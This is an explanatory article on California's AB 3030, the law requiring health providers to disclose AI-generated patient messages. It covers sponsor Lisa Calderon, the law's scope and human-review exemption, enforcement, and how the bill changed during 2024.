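# Lisa Calderon and AB 3030, California's law on telling patients when AI wrote the message

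## Who is Lisa Calderon, and why did she want patients told about AI?

Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) is a California law that requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video) wrote a message about their health. They must also tell patients how to reach a person instead. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health professional read and reviewed the message.

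Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. The enacted text, *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024), names Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, the legislature's lower house. The bill uses the word "disclaimer" for the notice to patients.

### A career mostly outside technology

Calderon grew up in California's Central Valley, where her parents and grandmother worked in fields, farms and factories. According to her Assembly office's *Biography*, she waited tables to pay for college at California State University, Sacramento, and then became one of the state's first Latina legislative aides, working for Willie Brown, who was Speaker of the Assembly. She also organized against Proposition 187, a 1994 ballot measure that aimed to cut off public services to undocumented immigrants. In 1996 she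 moved to Edison International, the parent company of the utility Southern California Edison, and stayed until 2020. She was its government affairs director, according to *Lisa Calderon*, a profile by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters.

Calderon entered the Assembly in December 2020, succeeding her stepson, Ian Calderon. Her district, the 56th since 2022, includes Whittier, other parts of southeastern Los Angeles County and part of the San Gabriel Valley. In November 2026 she won a fourth term with 68.4% of the vote against Jessica Martinez, the Republican she has beaten in every general election since 2020. The figure could still change slightly, because the secretary of state has until December 11 to certify the count, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

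Most of her legislative work has been on other subjects, above all insurance, but also student financial aid, foster youth, wildfire smoke, drought and energy bills. She was reappointed chair of the Assembly's Insurance Committee for the 2025–26 session. In her office's *Assemblymember Lisa Calderon Responds to Insurance Committee Chair Assignment* (2024), she described the job as making sure that Californians have access to insurance, though the committee does not handle health insurance. She also sat on the committees for Appropriations, Emergency Management, Human Services, and Utilities and Energy. It is not yet clear whether she will keep the chair. As of early December 2026, the Insurance Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Insurance* lists no leadership for the 2027–28 session.

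AB 3030 is somewhat unusual for Calderon, though it wasn't her first health bill. She had written a bill to protect Californians' lungs during the wildfires, and the California Society for Respiratory Care named her its legislator of the year for 2022. AB 3030 seems to have been her own project. Outside groups in Sacramento often "sponsor" bills, which means they bring the idea to a legislator and lobby for it, but AB 3030's only sponsor was Calderon.

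### Generative AI and the patient portal

Before a committee of the California Legislature hears a bill, its staff write a committee analysis that explains the bill, gives the staff's view of it and usually includes a short statement from the bill's author. A useful one for AB 3030 is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), which staff prepared for a hearing on April 23, 2024. It gives Calderon's reasons and the staff's own reasons separately, and they differ.

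The analysis explains generative AI by contrasting it with an older kind, predictive AI. Netflix uses predictive AI to suggest shows, based on what the system has learned from users' viewing habits. ChatGPT is a generative system that produces new paragraphs after being trained on an enormous body of text. Generative systems that work with language are called large language models.

Language models write by estimating which word or symbol should come next, given the text so far, and adding it. They repeat this until they estimate that the text should end. Nothing in this procedure requires the result to be true, so a model can produce a fluent, confident sentence that is false, usually called a hallucination. The staff's description dates from 2024, and many newer systems also look things up or check a draft before they answer, but hallucinations still occur.

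One natural place to use such a model in medicine is the patient portal, the secure website or app where patients see their test results and exchange messages with a clinic. Suppose a patient asks whether a new pill is safe to take with an old one. Software can pass the question, perhaps with parts of the medical record, to a language model, which drafts a reply within seconds. A nurse or doctor may then read the draft, fix it and send it, or the software may send it without anyone checking it. The two replies may look identical to the patient.

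### Trust, confusion and "good governance"

In her statement in the April analysis, Calderon says that pilot programs around California were already testing generative AI to help clinicians write to patients. As AI becomes a larger part of health care, she argues, it is important to "maintain the trust between a patient and their provider" and to ensure that the information patients receive is accurate. To do this, she proposes the disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a provider directly.

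Calderon's point about trust is easy to follow, since a patient who learns afterward that software wrote what looked like the doctor's reply may start to wonder about all the other replies. Her statement doesn't explain how a disclaimer would improve accuracy, though, and a disclaimer doesn't correct errors in the message. Perhaps a patient who has been warned reads more carefully and calls the clinic when something looks wrong. Or a provider that dislikes disclaimers might have a clinician check each message, which the final law allows as an alternative. But that cannot have been her reasoning in April, because the version of the bill then before the committee required a disclaimer even on messages that a human had reviewed.

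The Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's physicians, supported AB 3030, and its *Legislative Analysis* (2024) quotes Calderon's fact sheet for the bill. In the fact sheet, she argues that health care is personal and that patients can take months to trust a provider. She warns that generative AI may cause unintended harm because patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and cannot tell what providers do with their data. Enough confusion could deter people from getting care they need, so she holds that providers who use the technology must prevent that.

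This claim, that undisclosed AI could keep sick people away from the doctor, is more ambitious than the one in April. Researchers could measure such an effect, but the passage that the board quotes includes no data. Patients learn from the disclaimer that AI generated a message, but not what happens to their information, such as whether the model's developer keeps it or who else can see it. AB 3030 therefore addresses only the first half of the fact sheet's complaint.

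The same fact sheet says generative AI has real benefits because it lets clinicians further personalize care, diagnosis and medical research. Calderon was not trying to keep AI out of the clinic, and her bill sets no limit on how much providers may use it.

On June 26, 2024, she presented the bill to the Senate Health Committee. According to CalMatters' transcript, she cited a pilot at UC San Diego Health that built generative AI into MyChart, a widely used patient portal. She told the senators that as providers adopt the technology, patients should know who they are communicating with, so that they keep their confidence in the care they receive. Pluribus News reported her saying nearly the same thing at a hearing in April, so this seems to have been a consistent main argument. She called AB 3030 "a good governance bill" that sought to ensure the ethical use of generative AI in health care.

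That modest label suggests a rule about openness, of the kind governments often impose on institutions, more than an attempt to make the technology itself safer. Aaron Bone, the Medical Board's chief of legislation and public affairs, testified beside her and similarly argued that the bill would make clear to patients whether they were dealing with a human provider or a software program, and would help them make decisions about their care.

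Her example doesn't match the bill closely. In both April and June, Calderon described the pilots as tools to assist clinicians. The law as enacted requires no disclaimer when a clinician reads and reviews the draft before it goes out, so the patient may never learn that AI was involved. Her principle that patients should know who is writing to them would, on a plain reading, cover those messages too. The law follows a narrower version, which treats a message as the professional's own once the professional has reviewed it.

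### What worried the committee's staff

The Privacy Committee's staff also wanted disclosure, but they based their case on three risks of AI: hallucination, bias and memory.

Staff's most vivid examples were about hallucination. A chatbot's misspelling of the Berenstain Bears, a family in children's books, is funny, but an AI medical assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol could kill the patient. Staff acknowledged that the Tylenol case was hypothetical. They argued that a known flaw in a fast-spreading technology would eventually hurt somebody, and that patients who knew the source of a message could treat it with "an appropriate degree of skepticism."

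Calderon never puts it that way in her own statements. She wanted the disclaimer to preserve patients' trust in their providers, while staff wanted it to make patients doubt some of what they read. The two aims can fit together, and the analysis itself calls trust between doctor and patient critical. If patients know which messages came from software, they can doubt those and still trust their doctor. But some might see the disclaimer and trust the whole clinic less, and neither Calderon's statement nor the staff's discussion addresses that possibility.

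The analysis gives two examples of bias. One is an algorithm from 2007 that helped doctors judge whether a woman who had given birth by cesarean section could safely deliver her next child vaginally. A study ten years later found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for white ones, and staff wrote that doctors performed more cesareans on Black and Latino patients as a result. The other is a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who ran recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. All five showed substantial racial disparities. These are serious findings, but they bear only loosely on AB 3030. The cesarean tool made predictions and didn't write messages, and telling patients that a phone system is AI does little to help those whose accents it can't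 recognize.

Staff used "memory" to mean that nobody could reliably remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Since a useful medical system would probably need patients' records, they feared a "privacy nightmare." Their argument conflates drafting a reply from a record, which does not store the record permanently in the model, with later training a model on it, which does. A disclaimer does not settle the privacy question in either case, though the question is real and close to the concern in the fact sheet about how providers use patients' information.

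Of the three risks, then, telling patients could plausibly reduce only hallucination. Staff also warned that these systems are often "black boxes", meaning that nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer. They urged policymakers to think carefully about when to limit the systems, but AB 3030 does not attempt to set such limits.

### The 2025 letter and other positions

Calderon's record on AI is small. Apart from AB 3030, its clearest item is a May 2025 letter she signed with 34 other California legislators, including a few Republicans. The U.S. House of Representatives was then considering a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The letter went to Speaker Mike Johnson, Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries and California's members of Congress. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca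 Bauer-Kahan, sets out the letter's arguments.

The signatories argued partly on safety grounds. They said that without a federal AI law, a moratorium would leave people unprotected from harms that states were already trying to address. Their examples, none of which concern health care, are AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fake nude images of minors circulating in schools, companion chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with children, and algorithms that show violent pornography to young people.

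The letter also suggests that the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to Congress. It cites *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on sports betting, which held that Congress cannot order states to refrain from passing laws. The decision also left Congress free to override state law by regulating private parties directly, so the argument is strongest against a moratorium that bars state rules without putting federal rules for companies in their place. The signatories concede that a patchwork of state laws is undesirable and say they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk systems. Until that comes, they say, states should keep experimenting with laws that Congress can learn from.

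Calderon had a stake in this, as AB 3030 was less than five months old and a ban on state AI regulation could well have applied to it. Still, her signature was one of 35. It shows that she opposed the moratorium, but it is little evidence of which arguments mattered most to her.

Her insurance work comes closest to AI in AB 1559, a bill she introduced in 2026 about the aerial photographs insurers use when deciding whether to renew a homeowner's policy. Her office's *Press Releases* describes the bill as addressing transparency about the images and homeowners' rights to prevent their misuse. Insurers could use software to analyze the photographs, but regulating them is not in itself a position on AI.

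In 2024, Calderon argued for AB 3030 on the grounds that patients should be able to tell who had written the messages on their screens. Neither her arguments nor those in the letter amount to a view on catastrophic risk, the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause deaths or damage on a huge scale.

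## What does AB 3030 require, and when does it not apply?

AB 3030 added a single section, 1339.75, to California's Health and Safety Code. The section requires a provider to give the patient a disclaimer only if the provider is a kind of organization the law covers, generative AI generated the message, the message concerns patient clinical information, and no licensed or certified human read and reviewed it.

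The wording below comes from the enacted text published by the California Legislature. It appears unchanged since 2024. *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists the same duties and definitions under existing law.

### Who is a covered provider?

The law covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and the offices of group practices. A health facility admits people for 24 hours or longer. *California AB 3030*, Wrigley's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists hospitals and nursing facilities among its examples. A clinic treats people who stay less than 24 hours, and the definition in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1200* includes dental, optometric and podiatric care. The definition excludes places that only give health advice or information, as long as the advice doesn't amount to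 practicing medicine, dentistry, optometry or podiatry. A physician's office is a solo practice, while a group practice must have at least two physicians in a partnership or corporation.

AB 3030 covers only the types of workplace it lists, which leaves gaps. A psychologist who practices alone is a licensed health professional but not a physician, and a private therapy office doesn't obviously fit the definition of a clinic. The law probably doesn't cover independent pharmacies either.

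The duty falls on the provider, not on the company that sold it the software. But the law firm Morgan Lewis advises that developers may need to modify their tools so that their customers can comply.

### Did generative AI generate the message?

Section 1339.75 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives" how to generate outputs, and generative AI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content" such as text, images, audio or video. A large language model clearly qualifies. A program that inserts a patient's name and cholesterol level into a fixed template most likely doesn't, because it follows rules a programmer wrote instead of inferring how to generate its output.

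The definition describes the system but doesn't specify how much of a message the system has to write. A model that expands a doctor's two sentences into ten has generated most of the message, but it is hard to say that a model has generated anything if it only corrects the commas in a nurse's message. This may not matter much in practice, since a professional who starts a message will usually reread it before sending it.

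It is less clear whether the law requires a disclaimer for machine translation. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to turn a doctor's English message into Vietnamese, and nobody who reads Vietnamese checks the result. The Vietnamese text is new and derived from the English, which fits the definition rather well. But the medical content is entirely the doctor's. A commentary on the legal site LexBlog uses language models that "generate original text" as its example of generative AI, and a translation isn't original in the ordinary sense. The doctor reviewed the English message, but not the Vietnamese one the patient received. Section 1339.75 doesn't mention translation, though its wording seems to favor a disclaimer here. A cautious clinic would add one or ask a bilingual nurse to read the translation first.

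### Is the message about the patient's health?

Patient clinical information means information "relating to the health status of a patient." It excludes administrative matters such as scheduling, billing and other clerical business.

Some messages are both administrative and clinical. A reminder that a chemotherapy session is on Tuesday is about scheduling, but it also reveals that the patient has cancer. The law has no rule for mixed messages. The reminder probably counts as administrative, because its purpose is to get the patient to the appointment. If it also included an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner three days beforehand, that part would be hard to call clerical. The law probably doesn't cover a newsletter sent to every patient about flu shots, because it contains nothing about any particular patient's health.

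AB 3030 doesn't regulate what messages contain, even clinical ones, as the LexBlog commentary points out. A provider can send inaccurate medical advice with the required disclaimer and still comply with AB 3030, though probably not with other laws.

### Has a licensed human read and reviewed it?

Under the human-review exemption, the reviewer can be anyone California licenses or certifies under the part of its Business and Professions Code that governs the healing arts. That includes registered nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, but not receptionists. The reviewer doesn't have to know the patient or the subject, so the law's wording would allow an optometrist to review a message about kidney disease, though other rules on what each profession may do might well prevent that.

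The Legislature didn't define "reviewed," which leaves unclear how careful the review must be. The law requires the professional to have both read and reviewed the message, so clicking "send" on an unopened draft can't be enough. But it sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to compare the draft with the patient's record, so a doctor who skims forty drafts in ten minutes has arguably read and reviewed all of them.

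The enacted text does not require the reviewer to document the review or any changes, although some legal guides, such as Chambers' *Healthcare & AI 2025* (2025), say that the exemption requires this. Keeping a record is still sensible, because a provider that relies on the exemption may need to show that somebody read the message.

The law also doesn't specify when the review must happen. Morgan Lewis reads the exemption as requiring review before the message goes out, which is surely the sensible reading, since a later review doesn't help a patient who has already acted on the message. Under that reading, the exemption is close to useless for live chatbots and voice systems, which answer within seconds, because a clinician would have to approve every reply first.

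### What the provider must tell the patient

If the duty applies, the place of the disclaimer depends on the format.

| Format | Placement of the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional written messages | Prominently at the beginning of each message |
| Continuous online chat, including chat-based telehealth | Prominently on display throughout the interaction |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
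| Video | Prominently on display throughout the interaction |

*State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a news column in a journal for medical regulators, counts voicemails as audio under AB 3030. According to Morgan Lewis, the disclosure requirement applies to each message, so a clinic can't tell a patient once that it uses AI and then send unlabeled AI messages.

The law doesn't require any particular wording, type size or language for the disclaimer. The provider also doesn't have to name the AI system or warn that it makes mistakes.

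The message must also give clear instructions for contacting a human. Calderon had spoken of contacting a provider directly, but the enacted law also allows the contact to be an employee of the facility or office, or some "other appropriate person." The front desk's phone number could therefore be enough, and the law sets no deadline for returning calls.

### Five cases

A patient asks through the portal whether her new rash could come from her medication. Software drafts a reply, and her doctor reads it, changes a sentence and sends it. The doctor works in a covered practice, AI generated most of the text, and the subject is clinical, so the reply would need a disclaimer without the human-review exemption. The exemption applies because the doctor reviewed the reply, and it would still apply if the doctor had approved the draft unchanged. But if the software then rewrote the approved reply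 in simpler language, the doctor would not have reviewed the message that the patient received.

Next, suppose a hospital sends a surgical patient home with access to a chatbot that answers questions about wound care, with no staff monitoring it. If the chatbot runs on a language model, the hospital must display the disclaimer throughout the chat and explain how to reach a person, because no licensed human reviews the answers. Questions about parking wouldn't need the disclaimer, but leaving it up would be simpler than switching it on and off. The disclaimer doesn't settle whether the hospital may use the chatbot this way. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces a newer California law that bars covered providers from having AI independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals.

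An automated call to confirm an appointment needs no disclaimer, even if a generative system produces the voice and every word, because scheduling is not patient clinical information. The call could need one, though, if a patient with diabetes asks whether to fast beforehand and the system advises him.

If the same system calls to explain a blood result, the call is about the patient's health, so without human review the system must speak the disclaimer at the start and end and tell the patient how to reach a person. A clinic could avoid this by having a nurse approve a script for that patient, as long as the system reads it without improvising. If the call plays a recording with the test value inserted, it probably doesn't involve generative AI.

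In the last case, a radiologist examines a scan and writes a technical report, then a language model turns the report into a plain-English summary, which goes to the patient without a human reading it first. The provider must put a disclaimer at the top of the summary, because the exemption depends on human review of the communication itself, and the radiologist never saw it. If AI had instead helped the radiologist spot a shadow on the lung, and the radiologist had then written to the patient unaided, AB 3030 would require nothing, because it applies only when AI generates the message to the patient. In an August 2026 analysis, the Medical Board of California notes that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to notify patients of AI use in their practice either.

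### Enforcement and the $25,000 figure

AB 3030 contains no penalties of its own (Duane Morris law firm alert, *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, 2024). It relies on the existing systems for licensing facilities and clinics and for disciplining physicians. Wrigley's chart nevertheless lists civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. That figure has a basis for hospitals but is wrong for clinics, and the law gives no such amount for physicians.

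For health facilities, AB 3030 relies on the enforcement rules in an article of the licensing code that starts at section 1275. *Health & Safety Code §1280* summarizes one part, under which the state health department notifies a facility of its deficiencies and agrees with it on a plan to correct them. A facility that fails to do so can lose its license. Another part, section 1280.3, sets fines. The text on the legal site Counsel Stack allows up to $25,000 per violation, unless there is "immediate jeopardy", which means that the violation has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death. The California Hospital Association's *Instructions for Calculating an Administrative Penalty* (2015) gives the same maximum. In cases of immediate jeopardy, the limit rises from $75,000 for a first penalty to $125,000 for a third.

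A hospital that forgot one disclaimer would be unlikely to pay close to $25,000. The department may not fine minor violations, and for others it must consider factors such as the risk to the patient, whether the violation was willful and how quickly the hospital corrected it.

The $25,000 provision also may not apply to AB 3030, because it covers violations of "this chapter", meaning the chapter on health facilities, and AB 3030 is in a separate chapter. The California Department of Public Health (CDPH) would presumably reply that AB 3030 adopts the whole enforcement article, including its fines. That seems the better reading, but a hospital could dispute it. The figure is even less certain for nursing homes. Section 1280.3 calls for penalty criteria only for certain classes of hospital, and AB 3030 doesn't mention the separate citation system that CDPH uses for long-term care.

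Clinics face much smaller fines. Under Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1229*, the department gives a clinic reasonable time to correct its deficiencies, and the clinic must post a list of them where the public can see it. If the clinic hasn't complied by the deadline, the fine is at most $50 a day, so reaching $25,000 would take at least 500 days. The department may also move to suspend or revoke the clinic's license, which is a greater threat than the fine.

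AB 3030 expressly gives the Medical Board of California jurisdiction over violations by physicians, or the Osteopathic Medical Board if they are osteopathic physicians. Wrigley's chart is out of date on this point. It quotes an April 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the chart has 2023), under which providers would face no licensing consequences merely for leaving out a disclaimer. The analysis describes an early version of the bill, and legislators later removed that protection.

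In 2024 the Medical Board of California expected minor enforcement costs from complaints about its licensees. Relying on complaints is a problem for this law because a patient who receives an AI message with no disclaimer will often assume that a person wrote it, and so have no reason to complain.

### Lawsuits, insurers and public chatbots

Section 1339.75 does not give patients a right to sue over a missing disclaimer. It leaves enforcement to the licensing authorities, and California courts are generally reluctant to find a right to sue that the Legislature didn't clearly create. Patients keep their claims under other laws. Someone injured after following bad advice in an AI message could still sue for malpractice, with or without a disclaimer, and California's Civil Code now bars the provider from arguing in defense that the AI system caused the harm autonomously.

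AB 3030 does not apply to health insurers when they act as insurers. If an insurer used AI to write a letter refusing to pay for an operation, the letter would concern the patient's health, but the law would not apply because an insurer is not a covered provider. A company that runs both a health plan and hospitals would have to follow the law for its hospitals' messages. Insurers' decisions are covered by a different 2024 law, SB 1120, which, according to Chambers, prohibits health plans and disability insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on AI. *AI in Medicine* (Ninan, 2024), an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, lists both laws among three on health-related AI and data that Newsom signed that September.

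AB 3030 also generally doesn't cover chatbots offered directly to the public. A person can paste a blood result into ChatGPT and get much the same explanation that a hospital's system would give, but the law requires no disclaimer because the company behind the chatbot isn't a health facility, clinic or medical practice. AB 1979 doesn't change this, because it treats businesses that offer health chatbots as health care providers only for the purposes of the state's medical privacy act, as the Medical Board explains. This omission is easier to defend than the one for insurers, since people who open a chatbot usually know they are talking to AI. A chatbot that posed as a doctor would be different, because only a licensed human may practice medicine in California. The board tells consumers to file a complaint about any AI system that impersonates a health care provider.

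## How did the bill change, and who asked for the changes?

Calderon introduced AB 3030 on February 16, 2024, and amended it on March 21, before any committee had heard it. The March version protected providers from every penalty for failing to tell patients about AI, and it required a disclaimer even on messages that a doctor had checked. The law that Newsom signed on September 28 does neither. Committee staff pressed for the change on penalties. Radiologists raised the issue of reviewed messages in April, and the hospitals dropped their opposition in June, when Calderon agreed to exempt those messages.

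No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. FastDemocracy's *Health care services* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, shows floor votes of 71–0 in the Assembly on May 20 and 40–0 in the Senate on August 30. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day, 75–0. According to CalMatters, the Assembly Health Committee discussed the bill for about three minutes and its Senate counterpart for two. Most of the bargaining evidently happened in private, so the successive versions of the bill and the staff analyses are better evidence of it than the hearings.

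### A rule without "teeth"

The March version covered only responses that generative AI produced for providers to send to patients online or by telephone. A provider that left out the disclaimer would not have faced licensing discipline or civil or criminal liability, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *Health care services* (2024), the staff analysis for an April 9 hearing.

The same analysis paraphrases Calderon as saying that the lack of "teeth" was meant to signal to the market that the state expected private companies to disclose their use of AI, and to strike a balance between regulating too little and too much. This is a fairly reasonable argument, because hospitals employ people whose job is to follow state law, and many would probably have added the disclaimer without the threat of a fine. But besides omitting penalties, the March text promised immunity to providers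 who ignored the requirement, which made it a rather weak signal.

The Health Committee's staff called the shield unnecessary because the bill created no specific civil or criminal penalty. They also feared that it would make it unclear who was liable for other mistakes. If a hospital's software told a patient to take the wrong dose, without a disclaimer, and the patient was harmed, the hospital might argue that its immunity covered the whole episode and not just the missing notice. Staff thought a blanket exemption would set a bad precedent for AI law, and that California needed one coherent approach to liability instead of a different rule in each bill.

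Calderon came to the April 9 hearing without witnesses and accepted all of the committee's amendments, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2024). Vanessa Gonzalez of the California Hospital Association said the hospitals had no position on the bill but were concerned about losing their protection from civil and criminal liability. The committee passed the bill 16–0.

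The hospitals lost only part of that protection at first. The April 11 text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Health care services* (2024), strikes out the general immunity from civil and criminal liability but still bars licensing discipline based solely on a missing disclaimer. It also makes section 1290 of the Health and Safety Code, which treats certain violations as infractions or misdemeanors, inapplicable.

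Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the remaining protections removed as well. They saw no reason to treat AI messages more leniently than human ones when AI messages called for more caution. They wrote that the exemptions would probably encourage providers to adopt generative AI "at the cost of patient safety" and would undermine the bill's goal. The first claim seems overstated, since immunity for a missing disclaimer saves a provider very little money. The second is much stronger, because patients can't be skeptical of AI messages if providers can leave them unlabeled at no risk. Calderon agreed to the change, and the committee passed the bill 10–0 on April 23.

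### Every letter, call and video

The Privacy Committee's amendments, added to the text on April 25, also made the bill much broader. Staff reasoned that online messages and telephone calls were only examples of written and verbal communication, so they extended the duty to all written and verbal communication, which brought in paper letters and video. The amendments replaced "responses" with "communications", which more clearly covers messages that a clinic sends when the patient hasn't asked anything. They also introduced the rules on where to put the disclaimer in each format.

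Staff also rewrote the definition of generative AI, adapting one from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order described models that emulate the structure and characteristics of "input data." Staff dropped that phrase because a system can take in text and produce a picture, which doesn't resemble the text.

Removing the shield made leaving out a disclaimer a crime, at least on paper, when about three months earlier it had carried no penalty. Nobody seems to have discussed this at the hearings. The bill placed its new section among the state's licensing laws for health facilities, and violating those laws is a crime. The June 18 version states that the bill would create a crime. The Health Committee's staff had apparently overlooked this when they called the criminal immunity unnecessary, and the hospitals' worry in April was more reasonable than it may have looked.

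### Messages a doctor had already checked

The California Radiological Society wrote to the Assembly Committee on Health before the April 9 hearing. It had not finished analyzing the bill, but it questioned whether patients needed a disclaimer on material that a professional had approved or signed. It said its members used AI to spot possible brain hemorrhages on CT scans and move those scans to the front of the queue. They also used it to draft preliminary reports that a radiologist then reviewed and finalized, to write parts of clinical notes, and to start emails that a physician edited and completed.

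The hemorrhage example is irrelevant, because software that sorts scans for radiologists doesn't produce messages to patients. The draft report is more relevant, since patients often read their reports in the portal, although radiologists write them mainly for other doctors. The email is the society's best example, because if a physician keeps one sentence of an AI draft and rewrites the rest, a notice that AI generated the email is nearly false.

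The American Medical Association (AMA) had set a stricter standard for review in principles it adopted in November 2023, which the committee's staff summarized. The AMA held that AI tools should not generate communications on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review. It also wanted disclosure whenever AI directly affected patient care, and it did not treat review as a substitute for disclosure.

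The April 25 amendments went against the radiologists. Earlier versions had let a provider add to the disclaimer that a human had reviewed the message. The amendments made this compulsory for written messages, so the disclaimer had to state both that AI had generated the message and that a human had reviewed it. This label was more informative than the one in the final law, and arguably the best fit for Calderon's principle that patients should know who is writing to them. However, a provider that paid a nurse to check every draft would still have had to include a disclaimer, which would have been longer because it mentioned the review.

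The Assembly passed this version in May. The Medical Board's staff had found no opposition when they analyzed it for a May 23 meeting, but by late June the Hospital Association was opposed.

### The June bargain

Calderon amended the bill twice in June. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) prints the June 27 text followed by the deleted June 18 text, so readers can date each change.

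On June 18, Calderon limited the duty to messages about patient clinical information, which excluded scheduling and billing. She also let providers direct patients to an employee or another appropriate person, not just a health professional. Reviewed messages still needed a disclaimer, and a violation was still a crime.

An amendment on June 27 removed both of those provisions. The new text exempted any communication that a licensed or certified human provider had "read and reviewed", and it replaced the criminal penalty with enforcement through the existing licensing systems. The earlier rule had dealt only with written messages, but under the exemption a nurse can also approve a recorded message or a video.

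The drafters also moved the section from the chapter on health facilities into a new chapter. This was presumably how they stopped a violation from being a crime. The move also created the doubt about the $25,000 fine for hospitals.

| Version (2024) | Messages covered | If a professional reviewed the message | If the provider failed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Online and telephone responses | Disclaimer required; mention of the review optional | No discipline and no civil or criminal liability |
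| April 11 | Online and telephone responses | Disclaimer required; mention of the review optional | No licensing discipline; section 1290 penalties switched off |
| April 25 | All written and verbal patient communications | Disclaimer required; must mention the review if written | Protections removed |
| June 18 | Only those about patient clinical information | Disclaimer required; must mention the review if written | A crime |
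| June 27 | Only those about patient clinical information | No disclaimer | Licensing enforcement; medical boards for physicians |

The Senate Health Committee heard the bill on June 26, the day before the second set of amendments appeared in print. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Health* (2024), shows Calderon thanking the committee's staff for helping to "strike a balance and address opposition's concerns" and calling the work "a heavy lift." Mark Farouk of the California Hospital Association then said the hospitals would drop their opposition because of the amendments. Brandon Marchy of the California Medical Association said the physicians' group was neutral. The committee passed the bill 11–0.

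Farouk didn't say which amendment had mattered most. The hospitals had raised concerns about liability in April, so removing the criminal penalty surely helped, but the human-review exemption probably affected far more of their daily work. In a joint letter dated August 12, the two associations wrote that they understood that patients want to know whether messages came from their providers. They thanked Calderon for "the most recent amendment" and stayed neutral.

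ATA Action (2024), the lobbying affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to Calderon on July 29 that it was happy to support the bill because of the recent amendments. It added that the term "patient clinical information" was broad and would need clarifying when regulators put the law into practice. That was a fair criticism, but the June 27 text didn't tell any agency to write regulations.

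On August 5, the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that may cost the state money. It released the bill on August 15 by a vote of 7–0, with further amendments. These seem to have been minor, because the final law's official summary, which CalMatters reproduces, describes the same duty, exemption and role for the medical boards as the June 27 text.

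### The supporters' case

The Medical Board of California gave the fullest argument in favor. In an analysis for the May meeting, its staff recommended supporting the bill because it would make patients more aware of how their care is delivered. They also noted that it matched new guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which recommends requiring licensed professionals to be transparent about their use of AI in health care.

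The recommendation was to support the April 25 version, which required disclaimers even on reviewed messages. The board kept its support after June, although the bill by then required much less transparency than the federation had recommended. The board did not publicly explain its view of the exemption, though a regulator might reasonably prefer a narrower law that passes to a broader one that the hospitals oppose.

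The Medical Board of California's summary for its August meeting contradicts itself on the human-review exemption. It correctly lists the exemption among the recent amendments, but a later paragraph requires the disclaimer on a reviewed written message to mention the review, even though an exempt message has no disclaimer. That paragraph is identical to one in the May analysis, so staff most likely carried it over by mistake, and the June 27 text contains no such rule. The summary also describes the exemption as covering written communications, when the text covers all kinds.

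The August summary lists only one supporter, Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group. It doesn't give the group's reasons, which may have differed from the Medical Board's.

### Would patients notice, and why only generative AI?

The Assembly Committee on Health's staff asked better questions about the bill than anyone did at the hearings, including whether patients would benefit from the disclaimer. Staff compared the bill with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles that recommends matching notices to the level of risk. People may stop reading notices they see constantly, a problem known as notification fatigue. Staff thought the disclaimer might well be useful and meaningful to patients, but that this was "not self-evident."

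The June amendments reduced the number of messages that need a disclaimer. Suppose a clinic's software drafts 100 messages a day. Sixty are about appointments and bills, 35 are clinical messages that a nurse checks, and five are clinical messages that nobody checks. The April 25 text would have required a disclaimer on all 100. The final law requires it only on the five unchecked clinical messages, where an error is most likely to reach a patient and do harm. A patient who rarely sees the disclaimer has more reason to pay attention to it, but this advantage disappears if cautious clinics label everything anyway, which the law allows.

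Staff also asked why the bill should single out generative AI. A clinic can send automated replies using fixed rules written by a programmer, and patients may mistake those for a doctor's words too. The Privacy Committee's staff gave a reason for the distinction, that hallucination is mainly a problem of generative AI. This is a good reason, though a limited one. A fixed template can contain a dangerous mistake, but a pharmacist can check it once and know what every patient will receive. A language model may write something new each time, so checking one message doesn't ensure that the next is safe.

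The answer fits Calderon's own argument less well. If patients need to know whether they are communicating with a person, the kind of software shouldn't matter, and a rule based on that principle would cover all automated messages that look as if a clinician wrote them. AB 3030's narrower scope makes more sense as a way to protect patients from hallucinations than as a way to protect their trust.

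### Did health care need its own rule?

The Health Committee's staff doubted this as well. They suggested that a general consumer protection law might handle disclosure better, since people could want to know about AI when they contact any business. Several other bills that year would have required disclosure in other settings, including SB 896, which covered state agencies that used generative AI to communicate with the public. Staff warned that the Legislature would have to reconcile the definitions in all these bills.

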